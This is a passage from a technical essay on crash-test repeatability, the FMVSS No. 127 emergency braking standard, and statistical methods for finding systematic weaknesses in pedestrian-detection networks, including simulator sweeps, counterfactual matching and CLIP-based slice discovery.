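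### Repeated crashes of the same car

Neither court set a number for how closely two tests should agree. NHTSA tried to measure the agreement in the early 1980s because it was concerned about its New Car Assessment Program, which rated cars for consumers from a single crash. *Results, Analysis and Conclusions of NHTSA's 35 MPH Frontal Crash Test Repeatability* (Machey and Gauthier, 1984) describes 14 crashes of 1982 Chevrolet Citations into a barrier. The cars were built consecutively on the same production line. Laboratories in Buffalo, Phoenix and East Liberty, Ohio, each crashed at least four of them. NHTSA examined variation from the laboratory, the instruments, the procedure, the dummy and the car.

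Later accounts list 12 crashes, four at each laboratory, presumably leaving out two extra ones. The main result was the head injury criterion (HIC), a number calculated from the deceleration of the dummy's head. In NHTSA's compliance tests, the HIC may not exceed 1,000. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), a review by Congress's auditors, gives a range of 495 to 954 for the Citations, with a mean of 685. The highest score was nearly twice the lowest, although NHTSA had made the cars as alike as it could.

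Meyerson, Zuby and Lund add in *Repeatability of Frontal Offset Crash Tests* that one laboratory consistently recorded the highest head and chest readings and another the lowest. This looks like a systematic difference between laboratories, but neither known differences in procedure nor the calibration of the dummies' heads explained it. Some of the variation came from the crash itself. The steering column moved by different amounts, so the dummy's head struck different parts of the wheel rim, and in two tests it missed the wheel. NHTSA could not determine how much each source contributed. A dozen crashes are too few to separate five sources of variation, especially if each laboratory has its own staff and instruments.

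From these results, GAO calculated that two HIC scores less than 219 apart are not significantly different, and that any score between 781 and 1,219 is indistinguishable from 1,000. The margin of 219 appears to be 1.96 standard deviations, which would make the standard deviation about 112. That margin suits a comparison between one crash and a fixed limit. When testers compare two cars after one crash each, both scores vary, and the margin becomes

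219 × √2 ≈ 310.

By this reckoning, GAO's criticism of single-crash ratings was, if anything, too mild.

The same figures illustrate the problem in *Paccar*. Suppose a car's HIC follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 112. If its average is 900, the car meets the limit of 1,000 on average but exceeds it in about 19 percent of crashes. For a 99 percent chance of passing a single test, the manufacturer must bring the average down to about 740, so the variation in effect tightens the standard by about a quarter. The spread might be smaller in compliance tests, which take place at 30 mph, but any spread tightens the standard to some degree.

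GAO also compared NHTSA's ratings of 119 newer cars with ratings GAO derived from the manufacturers' own crash tests, which essentially duplicated NHTSA's test. The star ratings matched for the driver's position in 55 percent of the cars and for the passenger's position in 45 percent.

Some measurements repeat much better than others taken in the same crash. Meyerson and colleagues, who worked at IIHS, crashed seven models twice each into a barrier that overlapped part of the front. In the pairs whose dummy readings they could compare, HIC scores were very similar, but bending forces in the neck were less consistent. Similarly, in a perception test, a car might avoid the dummy in every run while the distance at which its network first detects the dummy varies widely. Recording only whether the car hit the dummy would then make the network look more consistent than it is.

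### Pedestrian tests in the emergency braking standard

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a vehicle must be able to avoid hitting one ahead of it at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

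The rulings on dummies and truck brakes are directly relevant to such tests. If NHTSA left the mannequin's surface or outline open, two laboratories could present a camera or radar with different targets, much as J963 allowed different necks. The light, the speed of the car and the path of the mannequin also need tolerances that a test track can meet. NHTSA has already had to revise details of this kind. The Federal Register notice *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrects an error in the test with an obstructed pedestrian crossing the road. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, a proposal from November 2026 would also clarify the tolerances on test speed.

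A small difference in speed can change the result of a test. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² needs about 43 meters to stop from 62 mph, and about 1.4 meters more from 63 mph. If it would stop one meter short of a stationary vehicle from 62 mph, it would hit that vehicle from 63 mph if it began braking at the same point.

To give consistent results, a standard must also specify the number of runs, because a car may brake in one run and not in the next, as AAA's Accord did at night. Suppose a car has a 90 percent chance of avoiding the mannequin in each run, independently of the others. Its chance of passing is 90 percent if the test has one run, 59 percent if it must succeed in five runs out of five, and 99 percent if three out of five are enough.

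The manufacturers, however, have mainly questioned whether the standard is feasible. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it in 2024 and won only limited changes. In January 2025, the group asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. In *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report on Boursorama, the group calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology and the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. Its head, John Bozzella, adds that cars would brake unpredictably and that manufacturers might withdraw some models. Under the 1966 Act, these arguments concern whether the standard is practicable. The Sixth Circuit's ruling supports them only in part, because it allowed NHTSA to require technology that did not yet exist but not to require the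 impossible.

The group raised an objection closer to Chrysler's old complaint in a dispute over NHTSA's plan to add pedestrian braking to its five-star ratings. It objected that NHTSA had not published its pedestrian crash test procedures, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. NHTSA then postponed the changes to the 2027 model year.

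FMVSS No. 127 is still law, with a compliance date of September 1, 2029, for large manufacturers. The court case has been on hold since February 2025 while the Department of Transportation reviews the standard. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date for large manufacturers to September 1, 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the change were final, but the 2029 date still applies unless the agency adopts the proposal.

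The agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The agency feared that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay" in a statement that Perez (2026) reproduces in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

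### Exact tests and unexamined conditions

If a test closely specifies the mannequin and the conditions, and a car hits the mannequin, the manufacturer can hardly attribute the failure to the mannequin or the track. Which part of the car failed does not matter legally, because the manufacturer is responsible for all of them.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Pai's formula for the probability of failure adds up every input that the network gets wrong, weighted by how often it occurs on the road. The inputs in a standard test are a small part of that sum. Let T be the set of inputs that the test covers. Then

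P(failure) = Σ_{x in T} 1(x) · P(x) + Σ_{x not in T} 1(x) · P(x).

A pass suggests that the first sum is close to zero. It also gives some indirect evidence about the second, since a network that handles one pedestrian in dark trousers will probably handle another. But this inference fails when the error is systematic. A network that misses people in reflective strips can pass every run with a plainly dressed mannequin, however many times the test is repeated.

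A test can cover more conditions without becoming vague if it specifies a range. FMVSS No. 127 covers pedestrian braking up to 45 mph, so a manufacturer cannot safely prepare for a single speed. A range works here because speed is one number, and any laboratory can reproduce a chosen value within a tolerance. Clothing is harder to specify, because a requirement to detect pedestrians in "any ordinary clothing" would leave each laboratory to choose the outfit. NHTSA could instead publish a list of fifty outfits, with the color and reflectance of each. Every test on the list could be objective, but the cost would rise with each addition, and manufacturers could tune their systems to the list.

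Random selection would make such tuning more difficult. Suppose a laboratory draws 100 scenes from a very large catalog and passes a car that avoids the pedestrian in at least 95 of them. A car that would succeed in 99 percent of the catalog is almost certain to pass, and one that would succeed in 90 percent has about a 6 percent chance. But a car at exactly 95 percent would pass 62 percent of the time, so two laboratories drawing scenes separately would disagree about it nearly half the time.

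A manufacturer could exactly repeat a draw of tests that its car failed, which might satisfy the wording of the court's definition in *Chrysler*. But it could not have known the draw in advance, so it would lack the assurance the court thought manufacturers were owed. A larger sample would narrow the range of borderline cars but not eliminate it. Keeping a fixed list of tests secret would also prevent manufacturers from tuning their cars to the tests, but it would deny them the same assurance.

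A binding standard is therefore poorly suited to finding unknown weaknesses. Researchers and rating programs can search more freely because their findings do not have to support a fine or a ban on sales. Once they find a condition that makes a perception network fail, such as reflective strips on dark clothing, NHTSA can specify it exactly and propose adding it to the standard.

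## Simulated pedestrians: separating a cause from a coincidence

Engineers can repair a weakness, and regulators can write a test for it, only if they know which condition causes it. On the IIHS track, the researchers changed the dummy's outfit and kept the rest of the scene the same. Testers can't do this with ordinary driving images, where people who share one property, such as pushing a bicycle, may share others that make them hard to detect. They can check for this in a simulator, because they can record the circumstances of every pedestrian in every image. Two studies from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, used such records to find groups of pedestrians on which a network did badly, and then to investigate whether the property that defined each group caused the errors.

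### A record of every pedestrian

*Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. CARLA labels every pixel of an image by class, which gives a segmentation network its ground truth, but the version used in the paper did not link the pixels to individual pedestrians. Gannamaneni, Houben and Akila therefore added a sensor that traces 200,000 rays from the car, each to the first obstacle it hits. When a ray hits a pedestrian, the sensor looks up which of CARLA's 26 pedestrian figures (20 adults and six children) is there. The record includes the pedestrian's position, age group, skin color and clothing colors, as well as the height of the sun and the density of fog.

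The researchers filled a small simulated town with 150 pedestrians and 30 vehicles and drove a car through it to collect 10,099 images, all in the same weather. They trained DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, on 7,394 of the images, tuned it on 1,303 and tested it on 1,402. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points. To score each pedestrian, they cut the same rectangle out of the network's output and the ground truth and calculated the IoU inside it. This score can be wrong when two pedestrians overlap.

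### Moving one pedestrian across the street

In a single-property sweep, testers change one property in steps and try to hold the others fixed. For the first sweep, Gannamaneni and colleagues placed one figure, number 15, at grid points from 6 meters left to 7 meters right of the car's center line and from 10 to 35 meters ahead. They turned the figure in five directions at each point, which produced 2,046 images. They then averaged the scores of the five networks.

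The Lamarr Institute article describes this sweep. The IoU fell with distance, but not equally on both sides. It dropped when the figure stood 6 or 7 meters to the right, but stayed higher at short range when the figure stood 6 meters to the left. The article suggests one potential explanation, which is that the figure on the far right stood on grass. Pedestrians in the training images followed fixed routes, mostly on sidewalks and crossings, so the network was trained on few examples of people on grass.

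The training procedure is also evidence for a cause in the scene rather than a general preference for one side. The researchers mirrored training images at random half the time, so the network should have seen pedestrians about equally often on the left and on the right. But sweeping the figure's position changes the background, the contrast and the viewing angle as well as the grass. Replacing the grass with paving while keeping the figure in place would be a cleaner test.

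The second sweep kept the position fixed at 12 meters straight ahead and varied the figure. Scores still differed, and the number of training examples did not explain the differences. Figure 26 was common in the training images and scored well, but figure 8 scored about as well with far fewer examples. Figure 12, a child, was as common as figure 26 and scored worse. Most of the white-skinned figures scored lower than the brown and tanned ones, but with only 26 figures, the effect of skin color is hard to separate from the effects of clothes and body shape.

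When the researchers repeated this sweep at night, which the training images did not include, every figure's score dropped. The children's scores were consistently below 5 percent, even though all the figures stood under a streetlight. Figure 15 had scored well by day, but its score dropped more than those of figures 4 and 26.

Gannamaneni and colleagues were cautious about naming causes. CARLA's children are about half as tall as its adults, so they cover fewer pixels at the same distance. A low score for children might therefore be due more to their size than to their age, in which case short adults would be at risk too.

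### When two groups differ in more than one way

Outside a sweep, the simulator doesn't hold a pedestrian's position fixed, so a figure can score poorly because of where it appears. Suppose a network scores an IoU of 0.7 on every nearby pedestrian and 0.3 on every distant one, whatever the figure. If 80 of 100 pedestrians with figure A are nearby, their average is 0.62. If only 20 of 100 pedestrians with figure B are nearby, their average is 0.38. Figure B's average is 0.24 lower even though the figure has no effect on the score. Distance is a confounder, a property that influences the score and is distributed differently in the two groups.

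Confounding can even reverse the direction of an effect. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, work through an example in which weather affects both the brightness of objects and the camera's ability to detect them. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real vehicle. A tester who simply compares bright and dark objects calculates

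P(miss | bright) = Σ P(miss | bright, w) · P(w | bright),

where the sum runs over types of weather w. This formula weights each type of weather by how often it accompanies bright objects. To find the effect of brightness itself, the tester has to keep the weather as it is overall:

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(miss | bright, w) · P(w).

The "do" marks an intervention, in which someone sets the brightness instead of observing it. In the example, bright objects are missed less often, but making objects brighter causes more misses. An engineer who trusted the first calculation would brighten the camera images to reduce misses, but this would raise the miss rate slightly, from 5.5 to 5.66 percent. Using the second calculation, the engineer would instead shift the images toward medium brightness, which would lower the rate slightly, to 5.39 percent.

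### Pairing each pedestrian with the most similar one

After the 2021 study, the Lamarr Institute article announced plans for an "importance matrix" showing which properties influence performance. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) asked a narrower question, whether the property that separates two slices causes the difference in their performance. They trained DeepLabv3+ on the same 7,394 images and tabulated the IoU of each of 24,424 pedestrians.

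Let s(x) be the IoU of pedestrian x. The plain difference between slices X and Y is the difference between their averages:

Δ_plain = mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y.

The matched difference takes more steps:

1. Choose two slices that differ in the property under suspicion, such as all pedestrians with figure 4 and all pedestrians with figure 9.
2. Describe each pedestrian by the other recorded properties. The study used five: distance from the car, the visible share of the body, the number of pixels, the area of the surrounding box and the position of the box's left edge.
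3. Rescale each property to run from 0 to 1, so that meters and pixels become comparable.
4. For each pedestrian in the smaller slice, find the nearest one in the larger slice, using the ordinary straight-line distance

   d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²].

5. Discard every pair whose distance exceeds a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 0.2.
6. Subtract the scores within each of the n remaining pairs and average the results:

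   Δ_matched = (1/n) Σ [s(xᵢ) − s(yᵢ)].

In the invented example with figures A and B, matching would pair nearby pedestrians with nearby ones and distant pedestrians with distant ones, so the matched difference would be zero.

The method works only if the recorded properties are related to the score. To check this, the researchers paired pedestrians from the whole table. In random pairs, the difference in IoU had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching on a single property reduced this by up to 13 percent, and each additional property reduced it further, but by less each time. The properties were informative, but two pedestrians who matched on all five could still receive quite different scores. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and the method depends on averaging over many pairs.

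### Two weak figures with different explanations

Figures 9 and 23 had the lowest average scores. The researchers compared each with the four highest-scoring figures. A positive value in the table means that figure 9 or 23 scored lower.

| Compared with | Figure 9, plain | Figure 9, matched | Figure 23, plain | Figure 23, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
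| Figure 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Figure 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Before matching, the two weak figures trail figure 4 by similar amounts, 0.163 and 0.183. Matching removes about 95 percent of figure 9's gap, so its pedestrians scored badly mostly because of their circumstances, and a figure 4 pedestrian in similar circumstances would have scored almost as badly. Figure 23's gap grows to 0.222 after matching. This suggests that its pedestrians appeared in slightly easier circumstances than figure 4's, which hid part of the weakness.

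Gannamaneni and colleagues call figure 9's matched differences negligible, but that is a slight overstatement for the comparison with figure 8, where about a third of the gap remains after matching. That comparison's average also reflects the circumstances of figure 8's pedestrians, because figure 8 has fewer pedestrians than figure 9 and the algorithm starts from the smaller group. In the other three comparisons, it starts from figure 9's pedestrians.

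The study gives no margins of error, but we can make a rough estimate. If 500 pairs passed the threshold and their differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average would be 0.3/√500, or about 0.013. An average of 0.009 would then be indistinguishable from zero, while 0.222 would be far larger than chance could explain. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same pedestrian can appear in successive images and the algorithm can match one pedestrian to several others. Even so, the four matched results in figure 9 lie between −0.027 and 0.051, and those in figure 23 all lie between 0.221 and 0.240.

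The two results call for different training data. Generating more images of figure 9 would be inefficient, since the network already had about as many examples of it as of figures 4 and 24. More images of figure 23 could help, because it had only half as many examples as figure 26. But figure 8 scored well with relatively few examples, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. The researchers did not test whether adding images of figure 23 and retraining the network would help.

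### Searching the unmatched remainder

Figure 9's pedestrians still had a low average IoU, and matching had ruled out only one explanation. To narrow down the others, the researchers looked at which pedestrians in figure 4's larger slice the algorithm never selected as counterparts to figure 9's. These had an average IoU of 0.599, compared with 0.412 for the selected ones. Figure 4's slice thus contains some pedestrians in difficult circumstances, like those in figure 9, and others in easier circumstances, who are largely absent from figure 9.

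The comparison with figure 8 splits the pedestrians with figure 9 into two groups. Those who served as counterparts for figure 8 averaged 0.509, and the rest averaged 0.391. The algorithm made this split using only the recorded properties, not the scores. To find the cause, an engineer should first examine how the rest differ from the group that averaged 0.509. They might be farther away, for example, or more hidden. The engineer can then define a new slice by that property and run the matched comparison again. The study does not go this far, so it does not identify what made figure 9's circumstances difficult.

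### Limits of the matched comparison

Matching controls only for properties that someone has recorded and included. The five properties do not include the grass that the 2021 study suspected or the direction a pedestrian faces. If figure 23 happened to stand on grass more often than figure 4, the effect of the grass would appear in the matched difference as an effect of the figure. Even in a simulator, the record can be incomplete. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), which applies causal methods to CARLA tests, reports that the driving systems did not log some values by default.

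One setup in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* turned out to always create 120 other vehicles and at most one pedestrian.

Even if the figure does cause a matched difference, the comparison does not show which of its features is responsible. The figures differ in height, build, skin color and clothes all at once, so any of these could be the reason for figure 23's low score. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) had the same problem and left out one evaluation of skin tone because each category contained only one person.

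Testers can also match on too much. Suppose they compare children with adults and match on pixel count. Children are hard to detect partly because they are small, and the matching would remove that part of the difference. A small matched difference would then suggest that the network has no particular problem with children apart from their size, but it would still miss real children more often. The unmatched difference is therefore the better guide to where the danger lies, while the matched difference is more useful for deciding what to change.

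A threshold of 0.2 also permits some poor matches. The analysis includes boxes of up to 100,000 pixels, so if the rescaling spans the whole range, a difference of 20,000 pixels, the area of a box around a pedestrian 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, counts as only 0.2. Most pairs are probably much closer, since the algorithm takes the nearest candidate, but repeating the analysis with a stricter threshold would show whether the poor matches affect the results.

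The 24,424 pedestrians include none that the network missed entirely (an IoU of zero), which is the most serious omission for safety. The researchers also excluded pedestrians more than 100 meters away and those with boxes larger than 100,000 pixels. Suppose the network misses 30 percent of the pedestrians with one figure and scores 0.6 on the rest, while it scores 0.6 on every pedestrian with another figure. Both figures average 0.6 when the misses are excluded, but the first would average 0.42 if they were counted. The study therefore measures how well the network outlines pedestrians it has at least partly found, and a figure that the network often misses entirely could look harmless.

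The scores also appear to come from the images on which the network trained, which may help some figures more than others. In the 2021 study, some figures scored worse on the test images than on the training images and others scored better, perhaps because the test set was small. Figure 23's weakness is systematic within this table, but the 2023 study did not check whether it recurs on new images, in another town or in a separately trained network.

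A critic could object that matching makes a network's weaknesses look unavoidable. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that a controlled comparison can't distinguish errors that any model would make from errors due to a poor fit, for example because the training data underrepresent a group. Figure 9's near-zero difference shows that the network also does badly on figure 4 in the same circumstances, but training it on more images of those circumstances might improve its results on both figures.

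Averages over pairs can also hide errors that depend on a combination of conditions. The network might do worse on Figure 23 only at long range, or only when something partly covers it. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a CARLA experiment in which a tree partly covered a stop sign in extreme weather, and the perception system gave no reliable output within the necessary safety margin. That result alone does not show how much the tree and the weather each contributed. Running the same scene with only the tree, and again with only the extreme weather, would separate their effects.

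### Real pedestrians and edited images

Unlike a simulator, a photograph comes with no record of each pedestrian's pose, so someone has to add it. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, used photographs from 31 European cities in which annotators had marked the joints of 194,909 pedestrians. They used the joints to calculate whether each person's legs were together and whether the elbows were bent, and compared the miss rates of eight detectors. The detectors tended to miss people more often when their legs were parallel, their elbows were straight or they were seen from the side. The side view is a particular concern because people crossing in front of a car are usually seen from that angle.

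Since size could confound these comparisons, the researchers repeated them using only pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall. This is similar to matching but coarser, since it restricts only the range of sizes, and other confounders can remain. For example, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding joints in the lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the head or upper body. But a parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees too, so the effect of one joint is hard to isolate. Pairing people with the same number of hidden joints would help.

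Testers can also create the counterpart instead of searching for it. In 2023, Gannamaneni and colleagues considered new "what if" scenes too resource-intensive for an analysis of many pedestrians, even in a simulator. Generative image models can now edit existing pictures. *SeFaR* (2026) uses one to produce photorealistic variants of test images, and *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) varies one attribute of a scene while keeping the others fixed. In medicine, *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) generates versions of each test image with a different patient age or sex and measures how much the classifier's output changes.

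Edits can also test what a network relies on. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) changes an object's surface pattern, surroundings or material and checks whether a segmentation model still identifies the region correctly. *ContextShift* (2026) changes an object's context and distinguishes a detection with lower confidence from a complete miss, in which no predicted box overlaps the object sufficiently. Complete misses score zero and stay in the analysis, whereas the 2023 study left them out.

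An edited image matches the original more closely than the most similar pedestrian in a table does, if the editor changes only what the tester requested. A model that darkens a coat may also blur its outline or alter the pavement behind it, and the network may respond to those changes instead. Testers can estimate this effect by having the model regenerate the image without changing the coat. If the network's score still falls, the editing process accounts for at least part of the apparent weakness.

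## Searching photographs for groups the network gets wrong

A matched comparison starts with a group that someone already suspects the network gets wrong. Photographs of real streets rarely come with labels for who wore dark clothing or stood in shadow, so testers first have to find the group, a task researchers call slice discovery. A slice discovery method takes a set of photographs and the network's errors on them, and returns groups with high error rates, ideally with a description that a person can check.

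*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called the Systematic Weakness Detector. Testers choose the properties that define the groups in advance, so every group the method returns has a readable description, such as "adult, dark clothing". But the method can't find a weakness that depends on a property nobody listed.

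### Turning photographs into a table

The method has four steps:

1. Testers list properties that matter within the ODD. For pedestrians, the researchers chose gender, age, skin color, clothing color, blur and the size of the box. They added occlusion where the dataset recorded it.
2. They cut each pedestrian out of the photograph and record a 1 if the network got that pedestrian wrong (judged by IoU) and a 0 if it did not.
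3. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, assigns the properties. It converts images and sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentence fits the image. To label age, it compares the cut-out with a sentence about a young person and one about an adult, and picks the closer one.
4. SliceLine, a search algorithm for tables, examines every single property and every pair, and ranks the groups.

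SliceLine can't rank by error rate alone, because tiny groups often have extreme rates by chance. With the settings in the paper, its score is

score = 0.95 × (group's error rate − average) / average − 0.05 × (people outside the group) / (people in the group).

The people pushing bicycles in the earlier example made up 4 percent of all pedestrians, and the network missed them eight times as often as average, so their score is 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 24 = 5.45. A group with the same miss rate but only 1 percent of the pedestrians would score 1.7, and a group that small with three times the average miss rate would score below zero. The penalty guards against chance findings, but it also moves rare groups down the list, even if the network misses them often.

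### Correcting for wrong labels

CLIP mislabels some people, especially those who are distant or partly hidden, and this makes the measured differences between groups smaller. If half the people labeled "pushing a bicycle" have no bicycle, a network that does worse on people with bicycles will appear to handle them better than it does.

Let a be the share of people labeled as having a property who really have it, and b the share labeled as lacking it who really lack it. Let E₁ be the true error rate for people with the property and E₀ the rate for everyone else. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, the error rates that testers observe are

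error(labeled yes) = a · E₁ + (1 − a) · E₀

error(labeled no) = (1 − b) · E₁ + b · E₀.

Solving these two equations for E₁ gives the correction:

E₁ = [b · error(labeled yes) − (1 − a) · error(labeled no)] / (a + b − 1).

In the bicycle example, the network missed 160 of 400 people with bicycles and 340 of the other 9,600. Suppose CLIP labels 500 people as pushing a bicycle and is right about 300 of them, so a is 0.6. The other 9,500 include the 100 people with bicycles whom it overlooked, so b is 0.989. The network then misses about 127 of the 500 people labeled "bicycle", or 25.4 percent, and 3.9 percent of the rest. The correction recovers the true rate:

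(0.989 × 0.254 − 0.4 × 0.039) / 0.589 = 0.40.

Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate a and b by having people check 60 cut-outs for each label. When a + b is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information and the formula divides by nearly zero, so the method discards such groups as invalid.

The assumption that CLIP's mistakes and the network's are unrelated is doubtful, because the same conditions make an image hard for both. Suppose the 100 bicycles that CLIP overlooked were mostly behind parked cars, and the network missed 70 of the people with those bicycles but only 90 of the 300 people CLIP labeled correctly. The network would still miss 160 people in total, but the formula would now give about 30 percent. The researchers found in their experiments that the assumption does not always hold. Their full formula has extra terms to account for this, but the method leaves them out because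 estimating them takes too much human labeling.

### Tests with known answers

To test whether the correction works, the researchers first built an artificial table of 200,000 rows with nine yes-or-no properties, and made errors more common for some properties and combinations. The nine properties give 162 groups, 18 defined by one property and 144 by a pair, and about 30 of these groups were truly weak. They then replaced the true labels with noisy ones at three levels of quality and ran the experiment 100 times at each level.

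With good labels, at least 80 percent of which were correct, the search found nearly the same groups with and without the correction. With medium labels, merging the corrected and uncorrected results gave a list with more of the weak groups than the uncorrected search found alone. With bad labels, the uncorrected search found only the few groups with the strongest signal, while the merged list still included most of the weak groups, along with some that were not weak. The corrected error rates were either close to the true rates or too high, which the researchers consider safer than too low. But they added the label noise at random, which made the formula's assumption true by construction. The experiment therefore shows that the algebra and the search work together, but not how well the method works when CLIP and the network tend to make mistakes on the same images.

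The researchers ran a harder test on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. People had already labeled 40 properties of each portrait, so the researchers could compare a search using CLIP's labels with a reference search using the human ones. They tested an image classifier, ViT-B/16, which had to give "person" as its top answer and did so for 94.44 percent of the portraits.

All seven of the highest-ranked groups involved hats. According to the human labels, people who wore hats and were not bald made up under 5 percent of the portraits but accounted for about 38 percent of the failures. The table gives each group's error rate.

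| Group | CLIP labels, uncorrected | CLIP labels, corrected | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no eyeglasses | 33% | 54% | 45% |
| Hat, no goatee | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| Hat, not bald | 32% | 51% | 44% |

The correction brought the estimate closer to the human-labeled rate for five groups but moved it further away for people who were not smiling. For people without beards, it turned an 18-point underestimate into an equally large overestimate. On average, it reduced the gap between the estimate and the human-labeled rate from about 16 points to 10. The correction was more clearly useful for discarding "hat, pale skin", a false lead that the uncorrected search ranked first even though CLIP labels pale skin very unreliably.

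The seven groups also amount to fewer than seven separate findings. Most hat wearers are neither bald nor wearing glasses, so these groups largely contain the same people.

### Hats and the meaning of "person"

The classifier had learned its classes from ImageNet-21k, a large image collection in which "person" is on the same level as "artifact" and "pompadour" (a hairstyle). A portrait of a woman in a wide hat shows both a person and an artifact, but the classifier's top answer can name only one of them. The training labels were also inconsistent, since some pictures of people were labeled "person" while similar ones had a narrower label such as "bride" or "guitarist".

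The classifier fails to answer "person" far more often when someone wears a hat, and the reference search confirms this systematic pattern with human labels. It is less clear whether the classifier's other answers are wrong, because nobody set a rule for that beforehand. "Artifact" is a fair answer if the question is "what is in this picture?" but not if it is "is there a person in this picture?"

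The figures for women make the label explanation more plausible. The classifier failed on 69 percent of women in hats, which implies a failure rate of roughly 33 percent for men in hats. If women's hats are on average larger and fill more of the portrait, "artifact" would more often be the natural top answer. An engineer could test this by checking the probability the classifier gives to "person", whatever its top answer is. If that probability stayed high for people in hats, the scoring would be at fault, but if it dropped to nearly zero, the classifier would have a real weakness that could carry over to a pedestrian detector built on it. Gannamaneni and colleagues mention scoring with several accepted labels as a known remedy but kept the simpler rule.

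Pedestrian datasets have similar borderline cases, such as a person sitting on a stationary bicycle or a face on a poster. A group of such images can have a high error rate because the annotators followed a different convention from the one the network learned.

### Pedestrians in three driving datasets

The researchers then applied the detector to three networks for road and rail. They left out small pedestrians because neither CLIP nor a person could label their properties reliably, and because their size would have dominated the search. This makes the labels better, but it also removes many distant people, whose early detection matters at high speed.

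| Dataset and network | Average error rate | Worst group found | Pedestrians in group | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k, Faster R-CNN | 5.7% | Sharp image, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes, SETR | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
| RailSem19, Panoptic-FCN | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

On BDD100k, all five of the worst groups contained the property "not blurry". It would be odd if a detector had more trouble with sharp images than with blurry ones, and CLIP's frequent errors in labeling blur are another reason to doubt the result. Its label "not blurry" was correct for only 48 percent of the pedestrians who received it, and its label "blurry" was correct for 71 percent. The formula therefore divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which multiplies small differences about fivefold.

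The reported rate for all sharp pedestrians is 12.6 percent. Working backward from this through the formula suggests uncorrected rates of about 7 percent for pedestrians labeled sharp and 5 percent for the others. In a single comparison of groups this size, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The estimate also depends heavily on the 60 cut-outs. If the label "not blurry" were right 54 percent of the time, the corrected rate would be about 11 percent, and if it were right 42 percent of the time, about 16 percent. Both are compatible with a sample of 60. The part of the finding about partly hidden pedestrians is easier to believe, because the dataset records occlusion.

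The Cityscapes result is stronger. The corrected error rate for all pedestrians with dark skin was 5.9 percent, four times the average. The same backward calculation gives uncorrected rates of nearly 4 percent for people labeled as having dark skin and a little over 1 percent for everyone else, so the difference does not depend on the correction.

Its cause is less certain. About 45 percent of the people CLIP labeled as dark-skinned were not. If many of these were light-skinned people standing in shadow, shadow could have caused both the wrong label and the network's error, and the formula would attribute the effect to skin color. Comparing people of different skin color in similar light would help separate the effects of shadow and skin color. Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that Cityscapes has many gray-toned scenes. They tested on the training images as well as the validation images,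 so the error rates are probably lower than they would be on new streets.

The corrected error rate of 100 percent for the worst group in RailSem19 can't be taken literally. The researchers' results for the other groups imply an average of 64.4 percent, and they list the worst group as 46 points above average, which would put its error rate at about 110 percent. The correction formula apparently produced this impossible rate, which was then capped at 100. CLIP's label "young" was right only 42 percent of the time on this dataset, and the group combines it with another weak label. The network may well do worse on young pedestrians, but how much worse is unknown.

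### Clusters without preset properties

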